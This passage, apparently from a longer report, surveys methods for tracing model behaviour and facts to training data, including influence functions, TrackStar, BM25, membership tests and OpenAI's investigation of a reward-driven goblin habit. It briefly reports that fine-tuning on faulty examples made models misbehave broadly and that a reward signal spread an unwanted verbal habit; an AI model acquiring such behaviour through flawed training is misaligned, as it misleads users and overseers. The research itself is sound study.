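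In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly in general. As expected, removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on each example with a pattern associated with the behaviour, often worked about as well. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

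### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Developers can also trace a habit without calculating influence. When OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often, it mainly counted words and compared groups of replies.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked that a check of the model's verbal habits include those words. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies than before GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4.

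OpenAI then broke down the replies by personality setting and found that Nerdy accounted for an outsized share of the goblin mentions. Part of the reason was the setting's hidden instructions, which told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared replies that mentioned the creatures with replies to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher.

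That still did not explain why goblins appeared in other settings. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates had risen by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which the model was rewarded for it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI thinks later models picked up the habit because their training examples included replies from earlier ones.

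This is good evidence, mainly because the reward comparison held the task constant. But OpenAI has not published a retraining test that removes only the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from that reward. Ranking training documents might not have revealed this cause, because such a ranking doesn't include reward signals.

| Step | Could an outsider have done it? |
|---|---|
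| Measure how the words became more common | Partly, by giving the same prompts to old and new versions while both were available |
| Compare personality settings | Yes, by repeating prompts under each setting |
| Compare rewards for replies with and without creatures | No |
| Follow the habit through training | No, because OpenAI doesn't release the intermediate versions |
| Search the fine-tuning data | No |

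An outsider would have measured goblin mentions per reply rather than Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions, since that share depends on how many people used the setting. To separate the effect of the hidden instructions from that of training, an outsider with a copy of the instructions could have given them to an older OpenAI model through the paid interface. If the older model did not mention goblins, the instructions alone could not have been the cause.

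The comparison of settings also had to happen before OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so someone who started with GPT-5.5 would have found the habit but no setting to connect it to. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that OpenAI had also posted the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, on GitHub. The instructions prohibited GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons. Anyone who read them could tell that OpenAI knew of the habit and could see which creatures it involved, but not how it had started.

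## How outsiders' methods compare with full-access results

Outsiders cannot check their traces of a closed model's output against its training data, but researchers can test the same kind of search on a model whose training data they hold. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, then searched all 365 million passages in C4 for the sources of 5,415 facts. Each search started from a prompt and its correct answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

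They compared searches that need only the text with searches that also need the model. BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, belongs to the first kind, so any outsider with a copy of C4 could run it. So does Gecko, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. TrackStar, the researchers' own method, needs the weights. It compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the fact:

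TrackStar score = G(passage) · G(fact) / (|G(passage)| × |G(fact)|)

G is the gradient after corrections like those in influence functions, and |G| is its length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score is high when training on the passage would push the weights in the direction that makes the fact more probable. Dividing by the lengths keeps long passages, which tend to have large gradients, from topping every list. Even after the researchers compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, the index for C4 filled 87 terabytes.

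### Two measures of a good result

Chang and colleagues first measured how well each method finds a passage that states the fact. For each fact, they took the rank of the first such passage and divided 1 by it. The average over all n facts is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

MRR = (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankₙ) / n

If the first passage that states the fact is ranked 1st for one fact, 2nd for another and 4th for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. The paper calls this measure "attribution", but it measures how well a method finds passages that state the fact, and those passages may have had no effect on the model. A separate language model judged whether each C4 passage stated the fact. A manual check put that model's false positive rate at 13% and its false negative rate at 11%.

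They then measured what each passage does to the model, which the paper calls "influence". They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single passage, and recorded how much more probable the correct answer became:

rise = P(answer) after the step − P(answer) before the step

The results are averages over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Search of all of C4 | MRR | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
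|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was far better at finding supporting documents, yet TrackStar's passages raised the probability about 2.5 times as much as BM25's. BM25 might have retrieved the wrong supporting documents. A smaller test helps check this because it used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia summaries, and an existing dataset already marked which ones state each fact. Training on the marked sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved and 0.41 for BM25's.

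The second measure is also limited because it tests one extra step at the end of training, which is a different experiment from removing a passage at the beginning. A model that already knows a fact gains little from reading it again. The known supporting sentences raised the probability by only 0.32 points for facts the model already got right, compared with 1.10 points for those it got wrong. The sentence from which the model originally learned a fact could therefore score poorly.

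The measure also suits TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights roughly along the passage's gradient, which is what TrackStar compares. But comparing gradients alone doesn't guarantee a good score. A simplified version of TrackStar produced a rise of 1.95 points on C4, but only 0.04 without the division by length. The study is good evidence that a supporting document is often not the text that would move the model most, but weaker evidence about which documents taught the model each fact.

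### Names, priors and partial matches

Many of TrackStar's top passages look like mistakes but could help a model guess the answer. For "Lars Johansson speaks the following language: Swedish", the top passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, with no mention of a language. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of an Ethiopian-American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", it was a passage about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw.

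Such passages strengthen a prior, a general expectation the model uses when it lacks specific knowledge. A model trained on no text about Marnby could still place it in Lincolnshire, because many towns there have names ending in "-by". No single page would be the source of that answer, and a search for "Marnby" would find nothing relevant.

For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% mentioned at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Some passages supported the answer only indirectly. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, for instance, one passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages were errors, such as a podcast about video games and comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

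Investigators are often more interested in false statements than in true ones. Chang and colleagues therefore also searched for passages behind 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten results included a passage that stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of the statement, which is consistent with the model guessing. Someone tracing a chatbot's error may therefore be looking for a document that doesn't exist, as Willison probably was with his false biography. This evidence is incomplete, though, because TrackStar also failed to find a supporting document for about half of the true facts.

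### Whether the gap closes in larger models

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, so the passages that influenced the larger models were more likely to state the fact. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on text that supports an answer.

If that trend continues, a text search on a current chatbot's training data would come closer to finding what influenced the chatbot. But the trend rests on three models, and the largest answered only 32.4% of the full set of factual prompts correctly. It trained on 160 billion different tokens, whereas current models often train on tens of trillions. Part of the rise could also come from TrackStar working better on larger models, rather than from a change in how those models use text. Even at 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's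 MRR was about half of BM25's. The trend also covers only facts learned in pre-training, so it gives no reason to expect text search to get better at tracing habits from post-training.

### Removing the documents that a search finds

Removing documents and retraining is a more direct test of cause than one additional training step. Yu and colleagues did this with mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model that they fine-tuned on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Because 11,522 examples stated one of those facts, each method had to choose that many examples to remove. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning without the chosen examples and measured how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell from the 86% average with nothing removed.

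| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All those that state the facts | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK's choices, original version | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK's choices, improved version | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's choices, original version | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's choices, improved version | 28% | 46 points |

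The model still answered most of the questions when retrained without any examples that stated the facts. One likely reason is that mT5's pre-training data included Wikipedia, and the removals did not affect that data. The pre-trained model could not produce the answers, but a little training on related examples may have been enough to change that. The difference between 9 and 15 points could be due to chance, since each result comes from only three retrainings.

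BM25 thus found most of the supporting documents, but removing them lowered accuracy on the 50 facts only modestly. The best gradient methods found far fewer supporting documents, yet removing the examples they selected lowered accuracy three times as much. This effect was partly general, since removing the improved EK-FAC's selections also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same kinds. Some of those examples probably taught the model how to answer that type of question.

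The original version of TRAK did no better than BM25, so having the weights doesn't guarantee a better answer. When an outsider's result disagrees with an influence ranking, either could be wrong.

### When the wording differs

BM25 does well in these tests because the question and the source share words. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, had shown both its strength and its dependence on shared words two years before TrackStar. They fine-tuned a larger version of mT5 on sentences that stated facts, then tested how well each method could find those sentences. On real facts from Wikipedia, BM25 had an MRR of 0.776, compared with 0.677 for the best method that used the model.

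Another test used invented facts about entities with several written forms, so a question might mention "entity-3300" while its source used "entity-MMMCCC". BM25's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.877, and a gradient method's was a perfect 1.00. True sources made up 52% of BM25's top ten results and 99.5% of the gradient method's.

That perfect score overstates how well the gradient method works, because the method only had to rank a shortlist that always included the true sources. In tests by Chang and colleagues, TRAK's MRR was 0.401 with a shortlist that included 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

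Later tests vary in the same way. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, most gradient methods failed, but BM25 found nearly all the sources because they contained distinctive invented words. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured methods that detect shared words, and they reworded documents to reduce the overlap. Their benchmark also covers choosing training data and filtering out toxic examples. No method was best at every task, and simple methods sometimes matched gradient methods.

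In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) deliberately made text search harder. They trained nine models on encyclopedia articles about 3,537 invented subjects, then asked questions about those subjects. The search collection included decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts behind the answers. They also disguised some questions, for instance by framing them as role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

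On average, the best text-only method placed a correct article, or a rewording of one, in its top ten for 37.3% of questions. The eleven methods tested did not include BM25. Combining text search with the model's internal activity raised the figure to 42.3%. A ranking program reached 52.2%, but it was trained on questions with known sources, which an outsider does not have for a closed model.

Text search should therefore work best for a claim with an unusual name or date, like the Marnby sentence, and worst when pages on the subject don't contain the claimed fact.

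### Agreement between attribution methods

If text search and gradient methods usually ranked documents alike, outsiders could use text search instead, which takes less computation. Schoenegger and Roth tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), using 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as judged by a separate model, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets.

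For each test example, the researchers took random pairs of training documents and tested how well one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and similarity in meaning, both of which need only text. The pattern was similar for every model they tried.

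Word overlap is therefore a poor substitute for gradients, at least in fine-tuning. Schoenegger and Roth read the documents and found that BM25 often matched examples because they shared stock instructions. Gradient methods more often grouped examples that called for similar behaviour, even if their subjects were unrelated.

Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, and the researchers did not retrain any model to find out. The pairs came from 1,000 randomly chosen documents, many of which probably had little to do with the test example. Methods could disagree about the order of irrelevant documents and still agree on the few that matter. However, agreement between families was also low on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

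None of these studies tested exact phrase search, the method infini-gram offers. BM25 accepts shared words in any order, whereas infini-gram needs them in sequence, so infini-gram would probably miss more supporting documents but be better at finding copied text. OLMoTrace's developers scored its results for relevance, and nobody appears to have retrained OLMo without the documents it retrieves. For a closed model, searching a proxy corpus adds another source of error, which only the model's developer could measure.

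### Membership tests on text with a known history

Membership tests have been checked more thoroughly. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they also removed web pages that matched the inserted texts. The texts assigned a count of zero are ideal non-members, because only chance separates them from the members.

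These are the AUCs for the plain loss score on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

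With one copy, the test barely beat guessing, much as it did for Pythia. With 64 copies, it was almost perfect. Min-K%++ did better at four copies, reaching 0.620 for the books and 0.731 for the exam questions. For books with 256 copies, however, it reached only 0.949, while the loss score was perfect. This agrees with Hayes and colleagues' findings on repetition.

Sixty-four copies of a text may not be enough to show that a current chatbot was trained on it. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace when the training corpus is larger, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their largest model. But larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text.

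Detection also depends on when a text appears in training. In a separate experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, and the finished models showed no sign of having memorised them. A developer could therefore have trained on the Marnby page many times early on, and the best available test might still miss it.

Researchers have done much less to check tests that need only text replies against known training data. Shi and colleagues tried three such tests on OLMo 2, but not DE-COP, the multiple-choice quiz used in the O'Reilly study. Hubble has suitable material for checking DE-COP because it includes pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one of which the researchers picked at random to insert. However, Wei and colleagues compared the model's loss on the two sentences rather than asking it to choose between them.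 Models without post-training might also answer such a quiz poorly.

### Extraction

Hubble also lets researchers compare extraction with loss on the same text. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the model's loss on that passage by more than chance would explain. The model did not begin to reproduce such passages more often until there were 16 copies. Because the number of copies is known, this directly confirms that extraction misses text that a more sensitive measure can detect.

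The same models help to explain why Llama 3.1 could reproduce most of a Harry Potter book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-known books into the training data equally often. The smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly better. Fame in itself seems to add little, so the difference is more likely due to the many copies and quotations of Harry Potter online. The comparison with a modern bestseller is inexact, because the inserted passages were short and came from out-of-copyright books.

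Extraction is less reliable for identifying a particular source, as the retraining experiment with near-duplicates showed. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of each biography instead of repeated copies, and those models could still supply personal details about the people described. Given only a name, the larger one did so more accurately than a model trained on identical copies, at least when there were many versions. A chatbot that can supply a person's birthplace and employer may therefore never have been trained on the text where the investigator found them.

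The models also memorised some kinds of detail better than others. If a chatbot can give the name of Marnby's clockmaker but not the date of his repairs, its training data could still include a page with both.

Outsiders can't check passages extracted from commercial chatbots against the actual training data. Proxy corpora and court records sometimes confirm that a company could have had, or did have, the text, but they can't show how many copies the model was trained on.

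### Model comparison

An outsider comparing models would ideally have two like those in a Hubble pair, which have the same size, design and training procedure. The inserted texts make up only 0.016% of the larger corpus. If only one model can complete a biography, the inserted text is almost certainly the reason.

Even this comparison can mislead. For three of the benchmarks, a single inserted copy of a question improved the model's answers to it. Wei and colleagues also inserted questions from WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a missing word, in one format and tested the model on them in another. The model did worse on these questions than on ones it had never seen. An investigator who tried only the second format might conclude that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

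Commercial models have no such twins, and outsiders' comparisons of them have been only partly checked. OpenAI's account of the goblins confirms that comparing versions and personality settings can locate a habit. The test for distillation is better supported, because Rawat and colleagues tried it on student models whose teachers they knew. There is no check outside OpenAI on the claim that GPT-3 picked up "vegetative electron microscopy" from Common Crawl.

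### Origins that are not in any text

Even a perfect search of a complete training corpus would miss some causes of a model's habits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring system gives it a number, and training makes highly scored answers more likely, so the scoring system can cause a habit. When OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures, the goblins were in text the model itself had written, and no outside document had to contain them. A search for "goblin" in the pre-training data would have found many fairy tales and suggested the wrong explanation. Preference training can also spread a phrase that is uncommon in the accepted answers if it is even less common in the rejected ones.

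The text of a fine-tuning example need not resemble the output it influences. Schoenegger and Roth found that the model-based methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. The two have no subject in common, but in both the assistant explains a limit on what it can do or know. If examples of one kind can encourage the other, searching for phrases from a refusal would miss knowledge-cutoff examples that may have contributed to it.

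If a habit in a fully open model appears only during reinforcement learning, researchers can repeat that stage with a different reward and see whether the habit returns. Only the developer can run this experiment on a closed model.
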